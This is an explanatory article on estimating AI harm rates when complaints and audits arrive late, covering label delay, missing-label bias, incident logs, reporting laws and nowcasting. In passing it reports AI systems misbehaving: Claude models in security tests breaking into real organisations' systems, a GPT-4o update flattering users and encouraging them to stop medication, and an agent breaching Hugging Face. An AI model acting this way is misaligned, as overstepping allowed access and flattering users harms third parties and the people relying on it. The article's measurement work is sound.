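# Estimating harm rates from AI outputs when complaints and audits arrive weeks later

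## How labels for AI harms arrive late or never

The harm rate of an AI system is how often its outputs, meaning individual responses or actions, lead to a defined harm such as a financial loss or an injury. Harm is seldom visible when the system produces the output. A customer may discover weeks later that a chatbot's advice was wrong, a reviewer may find the error in an old log, and many harms are never recorded. Other fields have had this problem for longer. Banks often confirm card fraud only weeks after the payment, and they learn of a loan default months after lending the money. Researchers have developed methods for this kind of data, but how well they work for AI outputs, where the evidence is mainly complaints, audits and lawsuits, is an open question.

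Three documented cases show how long it can take for an AI output to be labelled harmful. In the first, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a traveller could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket's issue date, although the airline's policy excluded claims made after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights and asked for a partial refund on 17 November. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the answer on 5 February 2023, 86 days after the chatbot gave it. Three days later an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal ruled on 14 February 2024, fifteen months after the conversation, and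 awarded damages of $650.88.

In the second case, a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. According to the case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. At first he did not report taking any medicine or supplement, and he described the substitution only after treatment had improved his condition. The report appeared on 5 August 2025, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. His doctors never obtained the conversation log, so nobody can date the output or say exactly what it was. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, the reply included bromide but no specific health warning.

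In the third case, nobody complained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's Claude models, which should have had no internet access, broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest intrusion dates to April 2026. Anthropic found all three by 24 July, after starting a review of 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, from January, which it had found in August in transcripts the July search had missed.

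### Scoring a predictor on a stream

In computer science, a *stream* is an open-ended sequence of cases that arrive over time. A *label* is the recorded verdict on whether an output led to the defined harm. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) treats a case and its label as separate entries in the stream, and the label may arrive much later. The time between them is the *label delay*, which this literature calls verification latency. For Moffatt's conversation, the delay was 86 days if the screenshot counts as the label and 460 days if only the ruling does, so a record of harms has to specify which event counts.

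Suppose a company trains a predictor that gives each output a probability of having led to harm. The usual way to score such a predictor on a stream is *test-then-train* evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation. The predictor first commits itself on a new case. The evaluator then compares the prediction with the label, and only after that does the predictor learn from the label, so that no case serves as training material before it has served as a test. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, write the error after t cases as a running average:

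error(t) = (1/t) × (loss on case 1 + loss on case 2 + … + loss on case t)

The loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Since thousands of old successes can hide a recent run of failures, evaluators often average the loss over only recent cases or give older cases less weight.

This procedure assumes that each case's label arrives before the next case does. An evaluator running it on Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 would have had to wait until February or leave out Moffatt's conversation. Evaluators commonly leave such cases out, and Gomes and colleagues note that the loss can still be computed wherever a label is known. But Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that the average is biased when the chance of seeing a label depends on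 the predictor's own decision or on the label itself.

Late labels also hide *drift*, which is a change over time in the inputs, in the harm rate or in the relation between them. If an airline changes its refund policy, a chatbot answer that used to be correct becomes wrong, even though customers ask the same questions and the chatbot gives the same replies. Because the conversations don't show the change, only new labels can reveal it.

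Gomes and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a small experiment with 100,000 artificial cases and abrupt drifts after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 of them. Their predictor replaced parts of itself whenever a detector found a change in its pattern of right and wrong predictions. Most detections came immediately after each drift when labels were prompt, but about 10,000 cases late when labels were delayed by 10,000 cases. The delay also led to longer periods in which the predictor's accuracy was below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The experiment was easier than working from complaints, because the delay was fixed and every label arrived.

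Late labels also delay checks on predicted probabilities. A predictor has good *calibration* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5 in 100 of the outputs it gives a 5 per cent chance of harm turn out harmful. Checking this requires labels, so a company that has only last quarter's labels can check calibration only for last quarter's outputs, which may have come from a model it has since replaced.

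### Whether a label will come, and whether it has come yet

Gomes and colleagues sort streams into four settings, by whether labels arrive immediately or after a delay and whether they arrive for every case or only for some.

- **Immediate and fully labelled.** Test-then-train evaluation assumes this setting. A coding assistant comes close to it if every program it writes runs at once against a complete set of tests.
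- **Delayed and fully labelled.** A clinic has staff review every answer of its chatbot within a month.
- **Immediate and partially labelled.** Some users press a "thumbs down" button as soon as they read a bad answer, and most users press nothing.
- **Delayed and partially labelled.** Complaints belong here. They take weeks or months, and for most outputs none ever comes.

Researchers have studied the last setting least. Gomes and colleagues found that most work on learning from partly labelled data streams assumed that labels arrive immediately. Four years later, Oliveira and colleagues ranked label delay as the least addressed of the six data stream problems they listed.

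Prati and de Faria express all four settings with two factors. Let A be 1 if a label will ever come for a given output and 0 if none will. Let D(t) be 1 if the label delay has run out by day t, and 0 before that. The evaluator holds the label on day t only if both factors are 1:

available(t) = A × D(t)

With full labelling, A is always 1, and with immediate labels, D(t) is 1 from the start. Gomes and colleagues drop A and treat a label that never comes as infinitely delayed. Prati and de Faria keep A because the two factors cause different errors. A delay that is unrelated to the label and to the predictor only makes an estimate lag behind events, whereas the process that decides which outputs ever get a label can bias the estimate permanently.

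It also matters who controls which outputs get labeled. In an *audit*, an investigator selects outputs to check, each with a known chance of selection, and so knows from the start which ones will get a label. A company that waits for complaints learns that an output will get a label only when a complaint arrives, and it never learns that an output will not get one.

An invented timeline shows the consequence. A travel company's chatbot answers four customers in June, and complaints are the only source of labels.

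| Output | What follows | A | Label held on 30 June? | Label held on 31 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Wrong answer; the customer complains on 20 June | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 June | Wrong answer; the customer complains on 15 July | 1 | No | Yes |
| 10 June | Wrong answer; the customer bears the loss and stays silent | 0 | No | No |
| 12 June | Correct answer; the customer has nothing to report | 0 | No | No |

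Three of the four outputs did harm, but on 30 June the company knows of only one, and the other three look exactly alike in its files. A month later it also knows about the output of 5 June. Waiting, or correcting for how quickly past complaints came in, can account for that output. The outputs of 10 and 12 June will look alike however long the company waits, because no complaint about either is coming. Detecting the harm done by the 10 June output therefore requires evidence other than complaints.

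### Why silence is not a "no harm" label

Recording every output without a complaint as harmless would make the output of 5 June a *premature negative*, an output that counts as harmless only because its report has not yet arrived, and would permanently mislabel the output of 10 June. Gomes and colleagues describe a similar problem in data where each case can carry several labels at once. If annotators attach only some of the labels that apply, a 0 in the file may mean either that a label does not apply or that nobody got round to adding it, and the file gives no way to tell which. A visible gap would be safer, since an analyst would at least know what was missing. A complaints log has the same problem if it enters a 0 for harm whenever no complaint has arrived.

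Complaints leave these gaps because people rarely write in to say that an answer did them no harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes public systems in which people report an AI system when they feel they may have experienced something problematic. Most labels from such a system would be positive, meaning that someone reported harm. Negative labels would come chiefly from complaints that an investigation finds to be unfounded. *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Hill, 2026), published on 29 October, describes a lawsuit by a family who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to stop her epilepsy medication before her death in February. The complaint became public about eight months after she died, and a finding may still confirm or reject the allegation.

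With positive-only labels, test-then-train evaluation can give a useless predictor a perfect or near-perfect score, however the evaluator treats outputs that draw no complaint. If the evaluator scores only the outputs that drew a well-founded complaint, a predictor that calls every output harmful makes no errors. If the evaluator counts outputs without complaints as harmless, and one output in a thousand draws a complaint, a predictor that calls every output harmless is scored as right 99.9 per cent of the time.

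Quick public feedback sometimes works. Dai and colleagues recount how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in the third week of April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and by 29 April, about a week later, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Dai and colleagues caution that this fault seemed to affect every kind of user and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects a small group, in ways nobody would post about, could last much longer without anyone noticing.

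An audit labels both harmful and harmless outputs, because the investigator chooses which outputs to review before knowing how they turned out. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs found six harmful ones, four of them against the same organisation, and labelled the rest harmless. It missed the January intrusion, which was in transcripts that the search had not covered. An audit provides no evidence about outputs that had no chance of being selected.

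### Three kinds of missing label

How much missing labels distort the estimated harm rate depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, and Gomes and colleagues apply this distinction to data streams, as do Prati and de Faria. If 100 of 1,000 chatbot conversations did harm, the true rate is 10 per cent.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if the chance of getting one doesn't depend on the conversation. This is the case when a reviewer picks 100 of the 1,000 conversations at random to label. About 10 of the 100 will be harmful, and the plain average of the 100 labels will match the true harm rate, apart from sampling error.

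Labels are *missing at random* if the chance of getting one depends only on things the company has recorded, and not on the harm itself once those things are known. Despite the name, the selection can be deliberate. Suppose an automatic filter flags 200 of 1,000 conversations. Of the flagged conversations, 80 are harmful, and the other 800 contain 20 more harmful ones. A reviewer reads every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the rest. On average, the reviewer will find 82 harmful conversations among the 280 read, or 29 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. The company can correct the estimate because it knows how the conversations were selected. If it counts each unflagged conversation in the sample as ten, the estimate will average 100 harms in 1,000. This correction requires the reviewer to read at least some unflagged conversations, because otherwise the sample would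 include none of the 20 harms among them.

Labels are *missing not at random* if the chance of getting one depends on whether harm occurred, even after the company accounts for everything on record. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmed users complain and nobody else does. All 20 labels are positive, so the harm rate is 100 per cent of labelled conversations but 2 per cent of all conversations. The same 20 complaints could have come from 20 harms that were all reported, or from 400 harms of which users reported one in twenty. The company cannot tell which from the complaints alone, because it would also need to know the *reporting probability*, the chance that anyone ever reports a harm.

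Complaints usually fall into this third class because each step towards one depends on the harm. A person has to suffer it, notice it, connect it with the AI output and decide that reporting is worth the trouble. The organisations that Claude broke into did not notice. The man with bromism noticed symptoms such as fatigue and insomnia but thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Moffatt completed every step and then wrote to the airline for months over a few hundred dollars, which many customers would not do. Companies record little of this. A conversation log may show the topic and length of an exchange, but not whether the user later lost money or has time to pursue a claim.

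The delay can also depend on the harm. A wrong fare shows up on the next bill, but one man was hospitalised only after three months of slow poisoning. Prati and de Faria warn that when one kind of label arrives faster than another, the labels collected so far over-represent the faster kind, and their method for filling in missing labels only partly corrects the error. Gomes and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that learn from unlabelled cases became drastically worse when the labelled and unlabelled cases contained different mixes of classes. Complaints and the many conversations that drew no complaint are an extreme example of such a difference.

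One exception would be a survey asking a random sample of users what happened in the month after their conversations. If nearly all of them replied, and could tell whether the advice had harmed them, the labels would be close to missing completely at random. If most replies came from users with grievances, the survey would be biased in the same way as the complaints.

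## Defining the harm rate and keeping a record that can be corrected

If complaints about an airline's chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may be giving worse answers, more customers may be using it, or harmed customers may have become more likely to complain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents mixes all three. Dividing the number of harms by *exposure*, the number of outputs, conversations or people that could have led to the harm, removes the effect of wider use. The result means little until the company has defined what counts as harm, the unit of counting and the period covered.

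### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for these choices called SORT, which stands for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. An airline might ask in how many of each month's customer conversations about refunds its chatbot misstates the policy. The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harms.

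A small change in how harm is defined can change the rate a lot. For example, more customers receive a wrong answer than lose money because of it, since some check the policy before they pay. Researchers also disagree about whether to count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their working definition of an incident, and note that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes them.

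The harm rate depends just as much on the unit of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) compares three units for AI in hospitals: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which nobody looks at. If one stay in 100 ends in harm and each stay involves 300 outputs, the harm rate is 1 per cent of stays but about 1 in 30,000 outputs. Outputs are the most useful unit for comparing models, but someone must trace each harm to a particular output, and Santoro says current hospital records don't allow this. Makers of self-driving cars have an easier time because they can count crashes per million miles.

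### The self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues applied their template to conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. There is no public count of such conversations, so they based their estimate on proxies, which are related figures used in its place.

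1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 18 per cent were in the US, and scaled the number up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. They filled in the missing months by drawing straight lines between known values. US weekly users rose from about 34 million to 243 million over the two years.
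2. **Exposure.** OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, this share gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's test results, they took the share of undesired responses to be 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. That gives about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

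Harm therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60 per cent of these conversations to about 33 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous. They then varied the inputs at random, by a factor of about two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The pattern held in 58.6 per cent of the simulated cases. In 31.6 per cent the trends were too weak to classify, and in 9.8 per cent the harm rate rose.

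The reliability of the rate depends almost entirely on step 3. The harm figure is the exposure multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing it by the exposure largely cancels the user numbers and the 0.15 per cent. The 2024 rate of 60 per cent is simply the assumed share. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that its test conversations were "adversarially selected" to provoke bad responses and that the error rates are not representative of average use. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high, by an unknown margin.

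The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A fall from 60 to 8 per cent is a reduction of 87 per cent, but clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with the older GPT-4o found only 52 per cent fewer undesired answers on difficult self-harm conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of verdicts. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a steady bias cancels out when comparing two years. This is true as long as the measurement stays the same, but OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

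The exposure estimate also has weaknesses. OpenAI published the 0.15 per cent figure in October 2025 as a current estimate for ChatGPT that might change materially. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to all chatbots in both years. The figure is also a share of weekly users, so someone who has three conversations about suicide in a week is counted once, and someone whose single conversation runs over three weeks is counted three times. If the share of users who raise suicide changed between 2024 and 2025, exposure did not exactly triple.

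Incident databases give very different results. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people submitting news reports, had two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides. It had twelve for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three articles about wider patterns. Including two of those articles, one of them based on OpenAI's user figures, raised the estimated number of harms for 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically, had 77 matches for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues were left with three cases and a harm count of four.

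Dividing the four harms by the estimated 4 million would not give the probability that a harm is reported, because the two figures count different things. The individual cases in the databases are mostly deaths and injuries, whereas the estimate counts bad responses, many of which may have led to no injury.

### How long to wait before closing a case

A company must also decide how long to wait for reports about an output before it settles how to count that output. Moffatt's complaint took 86 days, so a 90-day wait would have included it but a 60-day wait would not. With a 90-day wait, though, the figure for June is complete only at the end of September, when the company may already have replaced the model. The right wait depends on the harm, since people can notice a wrong fare much sooner than a slow poisoning.

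A company should follow every output for the same length of time before closing its case. If it closed all of a year's cases on 31 December, outputs from January would have had eleven months to draw complaints, while outputs from late December would have had a few days. The harm rate would then seem to fall through the year even if it had stayed constant. The company should also count each complaint in the month of the output, not the month the complaint arrives. If it switched models on 1 July, many of the complaints received in July would concern the old model.

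Past complaints can guide the choice of how long to wait. If 95 per cent of known complaints came within 90 days, waiting longer adds little. But a company with only a year of records cannot have seen a harm that takes two years to surface.

The company should record a case that closes without a report as "no report within 90 days", not "no harm". A complaint that arrives on day 120 still belongs in the log. The company can leave it out of the 90-day figure, so that months stay comparable, and include it in a separate figure that it keeps revising.

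### What the log has to hold

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines for monitoring records and a template for incident reports. In the template, an identifier links follow-up reports to the first, and whoever files a report marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. A log for estimating harm rates needs similar fields, shown here with entries for Moffatt's case.

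| Field | Moffatt's conversation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Output time | 11 November 2022 | Puts the harm in the right month and starts the waiting period |
| Model version and settings | To come from the airline's own records | Ties the harm to a system that may since have changed |
| Harm time | Estimated: when Moffatt paid for the flights | Separates slow harms from slow complaints |
| Report time | 5 February 2023 | Gives the label delay, 86 days |
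| Source | Customer's email with a screenshot | Lets analysts treat complaints, audits and lawsuits separately |
| Duplicate link | The tribunal claim points to this entry | Prevents one harm from counting twice |
| Verdict | Misleading; airline admitted it on 8 February 2023 | Supplies the label |
| Revision | Tribunal awarded damages on 14 February 2024 | Adds the new verdict and keeps the old one |

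The company also needs to count all outputs by date and model version, including the great majority that nobody complains about, because this count is the denominator of the harm rate.

Duplicates need care because reports of one event can arrive far apart. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling window of four days, but Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage of an incident often continues for months or years, so one incident can become several entries. The extra reports may contain new facts, so deleting them would be a mistake. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent that other sources had already submitted. Linking the reports keeps that information and lets the analyst count each collision once.

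Human reports remain necessary even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

Entries in such a log keep changing as complaints arrive and courts overturn earlier verdicts. Overwriting an old entry destroys the record of what the company knew at the time. In the June timeline of the invented travel company, the log contained one June harm on 30 June and two on 31 July. If the company replaces the first count with the second, nobody can later see that half of the reports were still missing at the end of June. Analysts need this history to adjust recent counts for reports that haven't arrived yet. They also need it to test any method fairly, because a method that uses July's complaints to estimate June's harms as of 30 June will look better than it is.

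The remedy is to add new rows and never edit existing ones. Each row includes its entry date, so an analyst can rebuild the log as it stood on any day by ignoring all later rows. A simpler way to preserve earlier versions is to save a dated copy, or *snapshot*, every week. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable, which matters when the log may become evidence against its owner. Definitions of harm change too, so each verdict should include the version of the definition used to reach it. Otherwise, when a stricter definition counts more outputs as harmful, the model itself will seem to have become more harmful.

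### Tying a harm to an output

All this assumes that someone can match a complaint to an output. Moffatt's screenshot made that possible, but the bromism case has no conversation log, so there is no output time or model version to enter. A company can make matching easier by placing the complaint button inside the conversation or by giving each conversation a reference number. Even then, a business that builds on another company's model may see only part of what happened. Complaints that match no output should stay in the record as unmatched. If the company discards them, it will lose slow harms most often, because their conversation logs are the oldest.

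Sometimes people know about a harm before they know which AI system was involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents ran on its models. Until then, no one outside OpenAI could have assigned the harm to the right exposure. A log therefore needs both the date a harm was reported and the date it was attributed to a system.

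Even a matched output may not have caused the harm. A patient who followed a chatbot's advice and fell ill might have fallen ill anyway. Santoro stresses that the rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show whether the AI caused them, because that requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care. If 3 in 1,000 patients suffer a complication with AI-assisted decisions and 2 in 1,000 similar patients do without them, the AI accounts for about 1 complication per 1,000 patients, although no one can tell from the individual files which patient that was. For single cases, a graded verdict reflects this uncertainty better than a yes or no. The OECD's reporting framework, for instance, separates a direct cause from a contributing factor.

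Some harms are not caused by any single output. Mengesha and colleagues mention suicides of people who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Each reply may look acceptable on its own even though the whole exchange deepens a person's isolation. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an open problem to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The rate of these harms is better measured per person than per output. A user harmed over 200 conversations then counts as one harm among all users, and the log links that entry to all 200 conversations without naming any one as the cause.

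Privacy rules can lead a company to delete the evidence before anyone complains. Had Air Canada deleted chat logs after 30 days, its copy of Moffatt's conversation would have been gone for eight weeks when the email arrived. Keeping everything is risky too, because conversations can contain medical and other intimate details, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities even from pseudonymised data. They recommend keeping as little sensitive data as possible, for a documented period. One compromise is to delete the text early but keep the time, the model version and a reference number until the waiting period ends. The company could still assign a late complaint to the right month, but it would need the customer's copy to judge what the chatbot wrote. Total counts of outputs identify nobody, so the company can keep this measure of exposure after it deletes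 the conversations.

### Legal deadlines start after the harm has surfaced

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents set short deadlines, but these may not solve the problem of late labels. Article 73 of the EU AI Act (text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page) covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists similar deadlines for general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues describe California's SB 53 and note that New York's RAISE Act adopts its definition of a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

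| Law | Reportable events | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
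| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours |

Lawyers differ on when the European duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems begins. A July 2026 amendment postponed many rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act, while the reporting duty is in Chapter IX, under Article 73. Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay.

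The 15 days under Article 73 start when the provider, or where applicable the company using the system, "becomes aware of the serious incident". Within that limit, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The state deadlines also apply only once the developer has found the incident. None of these laws limits the time between an output and someone noticing the harm, which for complaints is usually the longest part of the delay. Anthropic found the January intrusion in August, so under a 15-day deadline counted from discovery, it could have reported the intrusion seven months after the event and still been on time.

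The laws do help with the quality of the record. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For general-purpose models, act legal describes updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. But providers may group similar incidents into one report, so a regulator that counts reports will undercount harms unless each report states how many incidents it covers.

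## Correcting recent complaint counts for reports still to come

The latest weeks in a complaints log look safest because their outputs have had the least time to draw complaints. Late reports can make up a large share of the total. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues saved weekly copies of ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, for eleven months. The first copy, from 30 June 2024, had 445 events for the week beginning 17 June. By December, the count for that week had grown to 870, so the first count had missed almost half of the events.

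A company that waits 90 days for complete figures learns about a fault three months late. It can instead use a *nowcast*, an estimate of the final count for a recent period, made while reports are still arriving. Actuaries developed such estimates to calculate how much money an insurer should set aside for claims not yet made. Epidemiologists now use them to track outbreaks.

### The reporting triangle

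Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers every week, and past complaints have all arrived within five weeks of the answer. At the end of week 5, the company makes a table of its complaints, with a row for each week of answers and a column for each number of weeks a complaint can take to arrive. Each cell gives the total number of complaints about that week's answers received within that time.

| Output week | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 5 weeks |
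|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 31 | 36 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 34 | 42 | ? |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | ? | ? |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | ? | ? | ? |
| 5 | 8 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The known cells form a *reporting triangle*. The latest totals for the five weeks are 40, 42, 25, 18 and 8, which makes it look as if complaints fell by four-fifths in a month.

The *chain-ladder method*, the standard technique in insurance, fills in the empty cells by assuming that complaint counts for recent outputs will grow by the same factors as the counts for older outputs did.

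1. **Find the growth factors.** Compare each column with the next, using only the rows that have both numbers. Between the first and second week, complaints grew from 32 to 72, a factor of 2.25. The later factors are 90/54 = 1.67, 78/65 = 1.2 and 40/36 = 1.11.
2. **Multiply the factors still ahead of each row.** For outputs that are two weeks old, 1.67 × 1.2 × 1.11 = 2.22. For outputs that are one week old, the product also includes the 2.25 and comes to 5.
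3. **Scale up the latest count.** Week 4 has 18 complaints, and 18 × 2.22 = 40. Week 5 has 8, and 8 × 5 = 40.

The same steps give 47 for week 2 and 33 for week 3. The corrected series is 40, 47, 33, 40 and 40, which shows no clear trend.

The factors also yield the *delay distribution*, the share of eventual reports that has arrived by each age. Here it is 20 per cent after one week, then 45, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. With these shares, the estimate for week 4 takes one line:

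expected final count = complaints so far / share that has normally arrived = 18 / 0.45 = 40

The company should therefore expect about 22 more complaints about those million outputs, which would raise their complaint rate from 18 to about 40 per million. If the number of outputs varies from week to week, the company divides each week's corrected count by the number of outputs that week.

### How wide the interval should be

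The estimate of 40 needs an interval. In the simplest case, complaints arrive independently of one another and the company knows the delay distribution exactly. The counts then follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the mean, and the uncertainty of the estimate is:

standard error = √(expected final count × share still to come / share already arrived)

For the two-week-old outputs, this is √(40 × 0.55 / 0.45), or about 7, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 26 to 54. For the one-week-old outputs, it is √(40 × 0.8 / 0.2), or about 12.6, which gives an interval of roughly 15 to 65. Both groups have the same estimate, but the newer group's is less certain because a single chance complaint changes it by 5, compared with about 2.2 for the older group.

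Intervals used in practice should be even wider, because the 45 per cent is an estimate. If the true share were 35 or 55 per cent, the same 18 complaints would imply an eventual total of 51 or 33. Complaints also tend to cluster, since one wrong answer to a popular question can produce a dozen. A *negative binomial* distribution allows for this clustering because its variance can exceed its mean.

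In *Negative binomial models for development triangles of counts*, Nieto-Barajas and Targino (2026) built such a model and tested it on ten simulated years of insurance claims. It predicted 2,858 claims still to come, with a 95 per cent interval of 2,605 to 3,129, which contains the average of 3,000 implied by the simulation's settings. This was an easy test because the simulated data came from the same model. The model also limits the variance of each cell to twice its mean, and real reports can vary far more than that.

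### Why recent reports make delays look short

Calculating the delay distribution from all complaints received so far would overstate the share that arrive quickly, because the slow complaints from weeks 4 and 5 have not yet arrived. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. Of the 133 complaints in the triangle, 80 (60 per cent) arrived within two weeks. Dividing 18 by 0.60 gives an estimate of 30 instead of 40.

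The remedy is to judge each delay only by outputs old enough to have shown it. Tariq, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcast-It*, a software toolbox for epidemics, do this by working backwards from the longest delay:

- Week 1 is the only week that has reached an age of five weeks. Of its 40 complaints, 36 had arrived by the fourth week, or 90 per cent.
- Weeks 1 and 2 had 78 complaints after four weeks, and 65 of these had arrived by the third, or 83 per cent.
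- Weeks 1 to 3 had 90 complaints after three weeks, and 54 of these had arrived by the second, or 60 per cent.

Multiplying the three shares gives 45 per cent, the same answer as the chain ladder, because each share is the reciprocal of one of the chain ladder's growth factors. Another approach is to fit a smooth curve to the individual delays. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) fitted one in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* by dividing the probability of each delay by the probability that a delay was short enough to have been seen.

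Grouping reports by the month they arrive can also make delays look too long. Greene, McGough and colleagues (2021), in *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, studied cases diagnosed between March and May 2020. The median delay was 2 days among reports that arrived during those months, but 7 days among those that arrived in June, when only slow reports about these cases were left.

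### Bayesian smoothing

The chain ladder works poorly with small numbers. If week 5 had drawn no complaints yet, the method would multiply 0 by 5 and give a final estimate of 0. Actuaries address this with the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which adds the complaints already received to a separate forecast of those still to come. If the company normally gets 40 complaints a week and 80 per cent arrive after the first week, the estimate for a week with none so far is 0 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.

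McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, use neighbouring weeks instead of a separate forecast. Their model splits each cell of the triangle, now counting only the reports that arrive at one particular delay, into two unknowns:

expected reports for week t at delay d = expected final count for week t × share of reports with delay d

The logarithm of the expected final count follows a *random walk*, in which each week's value is the previous week's plus a random change. The model estimates the typical size of these changes from the data. The method is Bayesian. It starts with loose assumptions about all the unknowns, then draws thousands of combinations of their values that are plausible given the reports so far. The spread of the final counts across these draws gives the interval.

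The statistical model assumes a maximum delay and a single delay distribution for all weeks in a *moving window*, the stretch of recent history used for fitting. It also assumes that counts usually change gradually. That suits an infectious disease, where this week's cases cause next week's. Chatbot error counts should also be similar from one week to the next, because a fault usually persists until someone fixes it. The assumption fails when a company replaces the chatbot's underlying AI model overnight. Smoothing would then pull the first estimates for the new AI model towards the old one's rate, when the company most needs to tell them apart.

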